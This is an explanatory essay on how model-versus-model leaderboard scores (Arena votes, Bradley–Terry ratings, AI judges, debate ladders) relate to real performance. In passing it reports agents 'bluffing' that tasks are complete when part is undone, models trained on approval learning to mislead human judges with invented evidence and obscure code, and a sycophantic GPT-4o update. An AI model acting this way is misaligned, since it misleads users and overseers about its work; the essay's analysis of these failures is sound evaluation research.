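# Keeping model-versus-model evaluation scores anchored to human-grounded performance

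## What a model-versus-model score says and what it leaves out

Developers and buyers of AI often compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, head to head. Two models answer the same request, and a person or another model picks the better answer. After many such comparisons, a formula turns the wins and losses into a score for each model. This score is relative because it depends only on how a model fares against other models. On an ordinary test, by contrast, a model that solves 70 of 100 arithmetic problems scores 70 regardless of how other models do.

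There are good reasons to prefer contests. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) noted in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed test questions leak into training data, that most are nothing like the open-ended requests people make, and that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer that anyone can write down. It is also much easier to ask thousands of strangers which of two answers is better than to get them all to grade by one standard. The drawback is that a contest score, such as 1500, means nothing by itself.

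### Where the wins and losses come from

The best-known rankings are based on votes from arenas, platforms where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The largest, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

A contest, or "battle", starts when a user types any request. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and can keep chatting first if the choice isn't clear. The site then reveals the names, and votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. It draws a new pair for the next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. New and leading models get extra battles. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the calculation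 reweights the votes so that this uneven pairing doesn't skew the scores, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the list.

Human judging is slow, so many evaluators use an AI judge instead, a model that grades answers or picks the better of two. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) ranked 167 models and model variants from 87,958 matches, with two judge calls per match. Volunteers would probably not do that much judging for a single paper. In July 2026 Arena described AutoEval, which scores new models using a judge trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people will like. The new model answers real prompts from recent battles, the judge votes, and a provisional score is ready in under an hour.

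Model-versus-model scores can also come from a debate ladder, which ranks models by their wins in debates with each other. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, built one from 50 questions in a standard multiple-choice test. One model is given the official answer and defends it. Its opponent is told that this answer is wrong and must argue for a different one. After two to five rounds, a judge that isn't given the official answer picks the winner. If it still hasn't picked one, the defender wins. Each of the 11 models debated the other ten in both roles on all 50 questions. Swapping roles matters because one side may be easier to argue and because the judge may favour whichever model goes first or last. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) counters the same two biases by running every debate twice.

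In Cao and Zhao's ranking, DeepSeek V3 had the most wins, with 759, and Mistral 7B had the fewest, with 230. Each of the 5,500 debates produced exactly one win, so the average would still have been 500 wins per model if every model had argued twice as well.

### From wins to scores

Counting wins works when everybody plays everybody equally often. Otherwise a model that has met only weak opponents looks strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model one hidden strength, θ, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their strengths:

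$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The unit here is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a lead of one logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Leaderboards then tend to multiply by 400/ln 10, about 174, which gives points on the scale that chess players use:

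$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Differences in performance at the top of a leaderboard are therefore smaller than the rating gaps suggest. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527. Its 7-point lead over the runner-up corresponds to 51 wins in 100. The tenth model scored 1501, and the formula gives the leader about 54 wins in 100 against it.

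Chance also makes these gaps less certain. If a model has 1,000 votes, all against one equally good opponent whose score we know exactly, sampling error alone still leaves a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. For this reason, Arena publishes a "rank spread", which shows the best and worst ranks a model could hold given the uncertainty in its own score and in the other models' scores.

Chess itself gets to its points by another road. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, adjusts ratings after each game and never fits all the games at once:

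$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result the win-probability formula predicted, and K controls how far one game can move a rating. If K is 20 and a model rated 1500 beats one rated 1600, the winner's E is 0.36, so it gains 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points and the loser drops by the same number. If the higher-rated model had won, each rating would have moved by only 7.2 points.

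Chatbot Arena first rated models with Elo updates, then switched to Bradley–Terry because the Elo ratings fluctuated too much and Bradley–Terry gave steadier scores and better error margins. *Chatbot Arena*, a blog post by LMSYS, the group that launched the platform, also explains that Elo suits chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and because clubs around the world need to update ratings without a central record. Neither reason applied to LMSYS, since a frozen language model's ability doesn't change and LMSYS had every vote on file.

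Suppose models A, B and C meet in 100 battles per pair. A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 70 times. By the table, 64 wins in 100 is a lead of 100 points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and should have won 76 of their battles instead of 70. No three scores reproduce all of these results. The best compromise, a plain Bradley–Terry fit, puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C. Those scores predict 62 wins for A over B and 72 over C. The total is 134, the same number that A won (64 + 70), and the fit matches the other models' totals in the same way. A single score per model leaves out how well the model does against each opponent.

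### The zero point

With B at 1000, A gets 1083 and C gets 917. But why put B at 1000? Add 500 to every score and A has 1583, B 1500 and C 1417. The gaps are still 83, 83 and 166, the formula uses only gaps, and so every predicted win rate stays where it was. For any constant c,

$$(R_A + c) - (R_B + c) = R_A - R_B$$

A billion more battles would measure the gaps between scores very precisely but still wouldn't determine c. Chiang and colleagues describe the model as "invariant to addition", and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the points scale as one where "only differences are meaningful". Elo updates have the same limitation. As long as K is the same for both players, one player gains whatever the other loses, so the average of a fixed pool stays at the starting figure the organisers picked.

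The zero of a rating scale is a choice, and papers choose differently. *Variational Decoding* puts one of its own models at 1000, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) puts Claude 2.1 at 0. In a technical post, Arena calls its own rescaling "purely cosmetic", which is right for predictions within one list, but subtracting scores across two lists is meaningless unless both have the same zero. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 in the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code. The November 2026 leader, at 1527, seems to be 403 points better and a ten-to-one favourite, but the two lists may have different zeros.

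The choice can cause trouble on a single list too. Suppose the organisers of the three-model ranking always keep the average at 1000. A stronger model, D, enters 100 points above A, and the gaps between the other models stay the same. The average of the four would be 1046, so the organisers take 46 points off everyone, and A falls from 1083 to 1037 even though it hasn't changed. Arena tied its agent scores to a set of established models in November 2026 to stop such drops, according to the changelog reprinted in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

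The reverse is easier to miss. If every developer releases a better model but the win rates between the models stay the same, the scores don't change.

### Stability and validity

Arguments about leaderboards often confuse stability with validity. A score is stable if it keeps its meaning over time, so that 1500 this year and 1500 next year stand for the same ability. It is valid if a higher score means more useful work. A leaderboard can have one property without the other. Its scores could stay stable for ten years while measuring how charming a model's answers are. It could also correctly rank models by the quality of their code every year, while the scale's zero point shifts so much that nobody can tell how far code-writing has improved.

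Fixing the scale's zero point doesn't guarantee stable scores, because the voters and opponents can still change. LMSYS ran into this early with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts 57 wins in 100 for the older version. The March version had left the arena by the time the June version arrived, so LMSYS listed a shift in users and a lack of common opponents as possible causes, along with a real preference for the older version. It then brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes. The March version's win rates held up, which suggests a real preference but doesn't rule out the other causes.

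The rules for counting votes change as well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the platform began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. These battles bring longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also brought two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, and Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry fit to account for them. These changes may well have improved the ranking, but they also mean that a score from April and a score from June summarise somewhat different contests. Arena's AutoEval post also calls human preferences "a moving target", since what users consider a good answer changes with their expectations.

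Validity is a separate problem, and an arena doesn't automatically solve it by using human voters. Arena's *How It Works* instructs users to decide which answer "best fits your needs". They read two answers and pick one, often within minutes. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so they can judge which reply is clearer and more reassuring but not which one is right. Someone who asks for code may vote before running it. The vote also doesn't show whether the user went on to use the answer or discarded it and did the job by hand.

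A vote also doesn't record how large the difference between two answers is. Choosing a working program over a broken one counts as much as choosing the nicer of two birthday poems. According to the AutoEval post, a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, so the formula treats two models that both fail the same as two that both succeed.

The best evidence that the crowd's votes are reliable comes from Chiang and colleagues, who found that they agreed well with those of expert raters. The votes are therefore not just noise. But the data was collected by January 2024, when bad answers were easier to spot. Arena says that obvious failures have since become rarer and the differences between answers more subtle, which makes mistakes harder for a quick reader to catch. AutoEval's rankings correlate with the live ones at above 0.98, but they are predictions of votes, so if voters reward the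 wrong thing, the judge will too.

Votes are still useful for some jobs, where preference is what matters. In the documentation for its arena tool, NVIDIA recommends arenas for questions like which caption reads better, and other methods where there is a right answer to check against. Problems arise when people treat a preference score as a measure of whether a model did the task.

Arena's own practice suggests it recognises the difference. When it began to rank agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools, it replaced pairwise votes with signals such as whether the user marks the task a success, whether a correction sticks and how the agent handles tool errors. Even these signals depend partly on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as complete when part of it is undone, which it calls "bluffing". In November 2026 it extended a separate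 index of agent failures so that AI judges from several labs read whole sessions, rather than relying on user complaints. In one of its guiding examples, a user tells an agent to put everything from some notes into slides, and the agent delivers slides covering seven of the eight points, which would satisfy a user who didn't count them.

### Four terms from the exam hall

School marks have long had the same problems. If a school gives an A in mathematics to the top tenth of each year's pupils, the grade is a relative score, and it can't show whether this year's pupils know more than last year's.

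Anchoring means tying a model-versus-model score to something fixed or to something that matters outside the contest. A school might decide, for example, that a pupil must solve a fixed list of problems to get an A, however well the rest of the class does. Linking is the calculation that puts scores from two editions of a test on one scale. For instance, teachers might repeat twenty of last year's questions in this year's paper and use the results on them to work out what a mark of 60 this year would have been last year. Drift is a change in what a score means when the people or models taking the test have not changed. If the repeated questions leak, a pupil who would once have got 60 might get 70 without being any better at mathematics. Re-norming means resetting the scale against a new reference group or reference point. Once nearly everyone scores above 90, the school might give today's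 average pupil a 50 and print a table that converts old marks into new ones.

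## Whether gains in arena scores match gains in useful work

To check whether rising marks mean that pupils have learned more, education researchers compare gains on the test that brings schools rewards with gains on another test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to drill for. If pupils have learned more, scores on both tests should rise. If scores rise only on the rewarded test, the likely cause is score inflation, which means that scores have risen more than the performance they are meant to measure.

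### The check in Kentucky

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools largely on changes in their results on a state test called KIRIS. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron's 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, checked those gains against NAEP, a federal test that covers similar material but has no consequences for the schools that take part.

Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to move an average pupil past 77% of the 1992 group. Reading scores on NAEP fell slightly over the same period. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but about four times as much on KIRIS. If NAEP is the right measure, almost none of the reading gain on KIRIS was real, and about a quarter of the mathematics gain was.

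Low effort on a test that doesn't count wouldn't hide a gain on NAEP, because it would lower pupils' scores in every year. A stronger objection to the comparison is that KIRIS may have covered skills that NAEP missed, but Kentucky's teachers didn't put much weight on that. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for the early gains than better knowledge or skills. RAND later ran the same comparison in Texas for *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, after its researchers noticed an odd relationship between scores on the state test and those on tests they had given themselves in a few schools.

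An evaluator can apply the check to an arena by comparing the gap in votes between an older and a newer model with the gap between them on some other measure of their work. This is harder than it was in Kentucky, where Koretz and Barron could express both gains in standard deviations. Arena points and the percentage of tasks solved have no common unit, so the check catches only large mismatches, where one measure changes and the other doesn't, or where the two rank models differently. AI also has no perfect equivalent of NAEP, because developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks too.

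### Votes for style

Voters like long, well-formatted answers. Three of the arena's organisers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, measured how much in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), measured in standard deviations. The fit estimates the weights γ together with the models' strengths. Length mattered most by far, with a weight of about 0.25 logits. A length difference of one standard deviation gave the longer answer an advantage of about 43 points, which turns an even contest into 56 wins in 100. When the organisers controlled for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B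 rose.

The platform later made this correction standard for text. It's an improvement, but it can correct too much or too little. Some answers are long because they are thorough, and the correction takes away part of the credit they deserve. The formula has no term for flattery or false confidence, so a model still gains from them. The weights also don't carry over from one use to another. In August 2025 Arena left the correction off its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

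A developer that knows what voters like can train for it. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The platform said that Meta should have made this clearer and added the public version, which ranked 32nd. The experimental version was probably not much more useful for real work, since it's hard to believe that Meta would have withheld it if it were, but nobody outside Meta could test it properly.

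### Picking the best of many variants

The Maverick episode also drew attention to private testing. A developer could enter several unnamed variants of a model in the arena and publish only the best-scoring one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. They acknowledged that some of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

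They argue that every score is partly luck, so a developer that picks the highest of many scores also selects for luck. In their simulations, this raised the published score by about 100 points with ten variants, according to one passage, or about 50 points with twenty, according to another. They also tested this in the real arena, where two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

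Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It added that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test variants as long as the platform has capacity.

Arena is right about luck, as a short calculation confirms. The expected excess of the best of N scores is

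$$\text{excess} \approx c_N \times s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the scores around their common average and c grows slowly with N. It is 1.54 for ten variants and 2.25 for fifty. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, sampling error gives an s of about 6 points, so the luckiest of fifty identical models should come out about 14 points too high. That is close to Arena's 11. After another 3,000 votes, the excess halves. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is nothing special either, since the error margin on that difference is about 30 points.

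But developers don't usually enter identical copies. A 100-point gain from choosing among ten variants requires s to be about 65 points, ten times the sampling error, so the variants must really differ in how much voters like them. The two versions of Cohere's larger model were 38 points apart, slightly more than chance would easily explain. A gain from real differences doesn't fade with fresh votes, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. Arena regards private testing as a service because it helps developers find their best models. It does if voters prefer the more useful variant, but if they prefer the more charming one, private testing efficiently selects for charm.

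Since September 2025, Arena has dealt with luck in privately tested models' scores by marking each score "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the model's release.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment with a result similar to Kentucky's. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of arena data. As that share went from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed limited benefit. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. That's fair, but the gain was still mostly limited to the kind of prompt the models had trained on.

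### Training on approval

Experiments with human judges give more direct evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs to win human approval. They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The trained models got more approval but weren't correct more often. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple checks people tried.

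Those models are old now, and the judges were short of time, though arena voters are often in a hurry too. Something similar happened in ChatGPT a few months later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the behavior partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in the trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that something was off.

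So votes can reward things other than useful work, and developers can train or select for those things. Yet in 2026 the text leaderboard scored the newest models too low, when one would expect their scores to be inflated.

### A nine-month tie

Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its text leaderboard in February 2026. In the week to 22 November, Opus 4.6 scored 1503 ± 3 and Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1503 ± 9, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly reprint of the leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Even if Fable 5.2's true lead were as large as the combined margin allows, it would win only 51 or 52 of every 100 battles against Opus 4.6.

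The leading scores moved a little more:

| Week in 2026 | Leader | Leader's score | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | Claude Fable 5 | 1505 ± 8 | 1504 ± 4 |
| 31 August – 6 September | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 1505 ± 4 |
| 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 1503 ± 3 |
| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1503 ± 3 |

The July and September figures come from IT之家 and refer to Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. IT之家 reported that the leader was still at 1527 in the last week of November. A 24-point lead over a model from February corresponds to 53 wins in 100.

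Other measures don't show a tie. Over the same period, the evaluator METR found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks the model 37th of 240 on Epoch's capability index, down from 2nd of 155 when it was released. It solves 27% of the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while the best model now solves all of it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its intelligence index, but the model was only seventh on the text leaderboard.

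This is score compression, where scores rise less than performance does. On the text leaderboard, scores from votes barely moved while the independent measures rose. The opposite happened in Kentucky, where scores rose on the rewarded test but barely moved on the independent one.

Developers tune for benchmarks, so part of the benchmark gains may be inflated as well. But Arena's votes on web development also showed a large gain. In the September list, Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, were nearly level on text, at 1504 and 1507. On web development, where users compare working pages, Fable 5.1 led by 1762 to 1629, which corresponds to winning about 68 of 100 comparisons. Absolute scores aren't comparable across the two leaderboards, but the gap between the same two models can reasonably be compared, and it was much larger on web development.

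### Why the text votes are so close

Perhaps most prompts are too easy to separate good models. When Arena introduced its "expert" category in November 2025, the category took in only 5.5% of all prompts. Suppose a new model wins 75% of the battles on those and exactly half of the rest. Its overall win rate is

$$0.055 \times 0.75 + 0.945 \times 0.50 = 0.514$$

which is a lead of 10 points. On expert prompts alone the lead would be 191. A large advance in difficult work could therefore be almost invisible in the overall score. Arena did say that expert prompts separate models more sharply.

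Easy prompts can't be the whole explanation. IT之家's September figures include a separate code list, apparently for programming requests in the text arena. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 led that list with 1552 each, and Fable 5 followed with 1551. Yet when Fable 5 came out in June, Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, recorded it 98 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on Arena's code leaderboard, which covers web development. Programming requests alone don't separate these models, at least when voters see only text.

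That suggests many voters can't tell strong answers apart. A voter comparing two web pages can click a button and see that it doesn't work, but a voter comparing two blocks of code has to run both or guess. Guessing shrinks the gap between models' scores, as easy prompts do. If four voters in five guess at random and the fifth picks the better answer 75% of the time, the better model wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points, instead of the 191 that a 75% win rate would give. Scores at the bottom of the list suggest the same thing. An undated copy of the text scores on Arena's site lists Fable 5 at 1506 and a small Mistral model from January 2025 at 1274. By the formula, the small model should win 21 of every 100 battles against Fable 5, one of the best models of 2026. It seems unlikely that its answers are better, or even as good, that often. More probably, both models can handle many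 of the requests, or voters couldn't see the difference.

The web development votes don't settle which explanation is right, because building a page is both harder for the models and easier for voters to judge than answering a typical chat message. To find out, someone would have to give experts a sample of the same text battles, with time to check the answers, and see whether they find a clear winner where the voters split evenly. If they do, the voters are missing differences between the answers, and if the experts split too, the answers are about equally good.

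The second result is quite possible. Models may have reached a plateau in everyday chat, where a better model can do little to improve a recipe or a polite email. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that for most purposes Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. He is one experienced user and didn't run a controlled test, but the leaderboards roughly agree with him. If so, the tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 accurately reflects their performance in everyday chat, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of general ability.

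Refusals may also affect the scores. Fable 5 declines some requests for safety reasons, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that its standing in independent tests dropped significantly where refusals counted as failures. The model refused 9% of the questions on one difficult exam. If a model refused one battle in twenty and lost those, but won 53% of the rest, it would win about 50% overall. That could hide a modest lead for one family of models, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7, at 1501, is level with them too.

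Easy prompts and voters who can't see the difference seem to be the most important of these explanations, but a real plateau also seems to contribute. The plateau can't be complete, because voters put Gemini 4 Carbon a little ahead. We can't tell from the votes whether they are responding to better content or a more pleasant manner.

### What users do with the work

Arena's agent leaderboard, launched on 4 June 2026, relies on how users behave instead of how they vote, including whether they download the files, complain or ask for another attempt. It uses what Arena (2026) calls "causal tracing" to estimate how far each model's outcomes exceed those of the average model. A download is a better sign of useful work than a vote, because people don't usually save a file they have no use for.

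These are the figures for the week to 22 November, except that the agent score for Gemini 4 Carbon is from a week earlier:

| Model | Text | Web development | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 | 16.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 1765 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 | 1819 | 19.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 1824 | 27.4% |

The agent column ranks the four models in the reverse order of the text column. This reversal is weak evidence because there are only four models, all from the top of the text list, most of the gaps in the text column are within the error margins, and the two leaderboards tested some models at different effort settings. Fable 5.2's lead on the agent leaderboard, which is built from real jobs, is harder to dismiss because it is 8 percentage points ahead of the next model, with an error margin of 3 points.

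Fable 5.2 scored 22.9% on confirmed task success and Gemini 4 Neon scored 19.0%, a much smaller gap than in the overall score. The week before, IT之家 had listed Fable 5.2 at 74% on the balance of praise and complaints, against 41% for both Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, although with a margin of error of 13 points. Fable 5.2 was also well ahead on how it responds to correction. So a good part of its advantage comes from how users react to it, which makes the "agent leaderboard" closer to a vote than its name suggests. Users who praise a finished job have at least seen the result, but they may not have checked it.

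The agent score is also still relative, and Arena redefined two of its signals in the autumn. But it does show that people react differently to models that tie in the text votes when those models do longer jobs and produce a tangible result.

### Expert tasks and the market

A proper audit would have experts grade the work of a few dozen models on the same jobs, then compare the results with the arena's ranking. The comparisons available for the newest models are much less complete.

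In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. They built the tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but no OpenAI model was in the top ten on the text leaderboard that week, even though an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had been listed since September. Kan and colleagues also called Gemini 4 Neon, which was third on the text leaderboard, an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

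That counts against using text scores to choose a model for specialist work, but it isn't evidence that the votes are wrong about chat. Kan and colleagues deliberately picked fields where the strongest models should matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra was also very new, and may not have had enough votes for a text score. It came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the GDPx ranking hides differences between kinds of work, just as an arena ranking does.

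Usage doesn't match arena rankings either. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. According to 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, it handled 252 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in the week to 29 November. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 100 trillion of them, making it the most used model for the sixth week running. A week earlier, it ranked 23rd in the arena for web development and outside the top 30 for text.

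Usage rankings differ sharply from the text leaderboard, but this doesn't show that the leaderboard is wrong, because usage also depends on price. DeepSeek's model costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, while Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 and $10. Token counts also favour automated jobs that process large amounts of text, and OpenRouter is only one part of the market. These figures show only that many developers find a cheap model good enough. Testing the votes against usage would require comparing models at about the same price and checking whether developers who try two of them keep the one with the higher arena score.

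## Where AI judges and debate ladders part from human judgement

Arena votes at least come from people who wanted something from the models. Many rankings now rely entirely on AI judges, and no person reads the answers. The judge is usually an ordinary chat model given the answers and some instructions, so its verdicts depend on both the model and the wording of the instructions.

### Picking a winner or giving a mark

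In pairwise judging, the judge sees a request and two answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) reprints a typical prompt, with instructions to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' order and length, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The evaluator feeds the verdicts into the Bradley–Terry formula. In rubric scoring, the judge marks one answer against written criteria, either on a scale such as 1 to 5 or as pass or fail, so a model's average mark isn't a score relative to other models.

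Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tried both methods on the same answers. They gave 15 models the facts of 988 cases, such as the logs of a server failure, without the experts' conclusions, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. The judge, a model called Seed 2.0 Pro, compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and separately marked each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six qualities. In every field, the best and worst models' marks were less than one point apart. In the scientific fields, 95–98% of the marks were 4 or higher. In the pairwise rankings, the same models were 345 to 490 points apart, depending on the field.

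*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that AI judges' scores for single answers also cluster near the top of the scale, often tie, and change when a judge scores the same answer again.

Zhong and colleagues take their result as a reason to rank models by pairwise judging, which they report spreads models 430 to 725 times as widely as the rubric does. That factor divides rating points by rubric marks, so it depends on the units, and it would have been between 2 and 5 if they had reported the ratings in logits. Pairwise judging does separate models that the rubric scores similarly, but a wide spread in points doesn't show that the answers differ much in quality.

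The reason is that points measure how consistently the judge prefers one model. Suppose A's answers are better than B's by d marks on average, and this difference varies between comparisons along a bell curve with standard deviation s. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(d/s)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Let A be better by a tenth of a mark. If s is 1, A wins 54% of the comparisons and leads by 28 points. If s is 0.1, A wins 84% and leads by 290 points, although its answers are still only a tenth of a mark better. A judge with a firm taste for numbered lists could put 300 points between two equally useful models.

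Closely bunched scores don't show that the models are equally good either, since the judge may be lenient. The evaluation method also changes the ranking. Zhong and colleagues entered answers drawn from the original expert documents as an anonymous contestant. In finance and IT operations, the same judge ranked these answers fourth in pairwise comparisons, behind three models, but first under the rubric.

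### How often judges agree with people

Human experts disagree with each other, so an AI judge can't be expected to agree with them every time. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval, its set of professional tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

Five percentage points may sound like nothing, but the difference in accuracy is probably larger. Assume that every comparison has a better answer, that there are no ties, and that experts and grader make their mistakes independently. If an expert finds the better answer with probability p, two experts agree with probability

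$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 71% when p is about 82%. A grader with accuracy q agrees with an expert with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and this is 66% when q is about 75%. On these assumptions the grader is wrong in 25 comparisons out of 100 and an expert in 18.

If those mistakes are random, they mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons, shrinking the gaps between models without changing their order. This is why judges look much better when researchers compare whole rankings. In 1,500 comparisons that both experts and the AI judge evaluated, Zhong and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, so about 95% of model pairs were in the same order.

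The overall figure hides large differences between fields. The correlation was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedical science, where the experts and the judge ordered nearly a quarter of the pairs differently. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to noise from interdisciplinary material, but a judge that understood biology less well than finance would produce the same pattern.

In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee of experienced members and judges was disappointed with the models' work, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from the committee's.

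### Preferences that people don't share

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because more comparisons don't remove them. The best-known concern is that a judge favours its own answers. Most tests of this use generated text, so they don't show whether the judge favours those answers because they are its own, because it prefers their style, or because they are better.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having judges score selections instead of written text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own and scored them slightly lower than others'. Judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

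Most evaluators hide the models' names from the judge. This removes the effect of the name, but a judge may still prefer prose that resembles its own, and it would then favour closely related models as well. In one reassuring check, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports only minimal bias among three judges towards models from their own families on its legal benchmark, which was built with the legal AI company Harvey.

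Evaluators also use panels of several judges, which help when the judges' biases differ but not when they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of models' behaviour converged with the models' descriptions of themselves, but people's ratings of the same samples did not. Adding judges, swapping the order of the answers or reporting how well the judges agree would not have exposed this difference. High agreement within a panel could even make the AI judges' ratings look like good evidence.

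In the same study, AI judges also differed from people in how they rated wordiness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the answer, against 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that the judges more or less counted words, while people perhaps also considered whether the words were needed. It doesn't prove that the judges preferred long answers.

When a judge rewards length, the effect on its accuracy depends on the task. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) included a baseline that chose between a right and a wrong answer by length alone. On mathematics it was close to guessing, at 50%. On programming it picked the working program only 31% of the time, so a judge that strongly favoured length would have done worse than chance.

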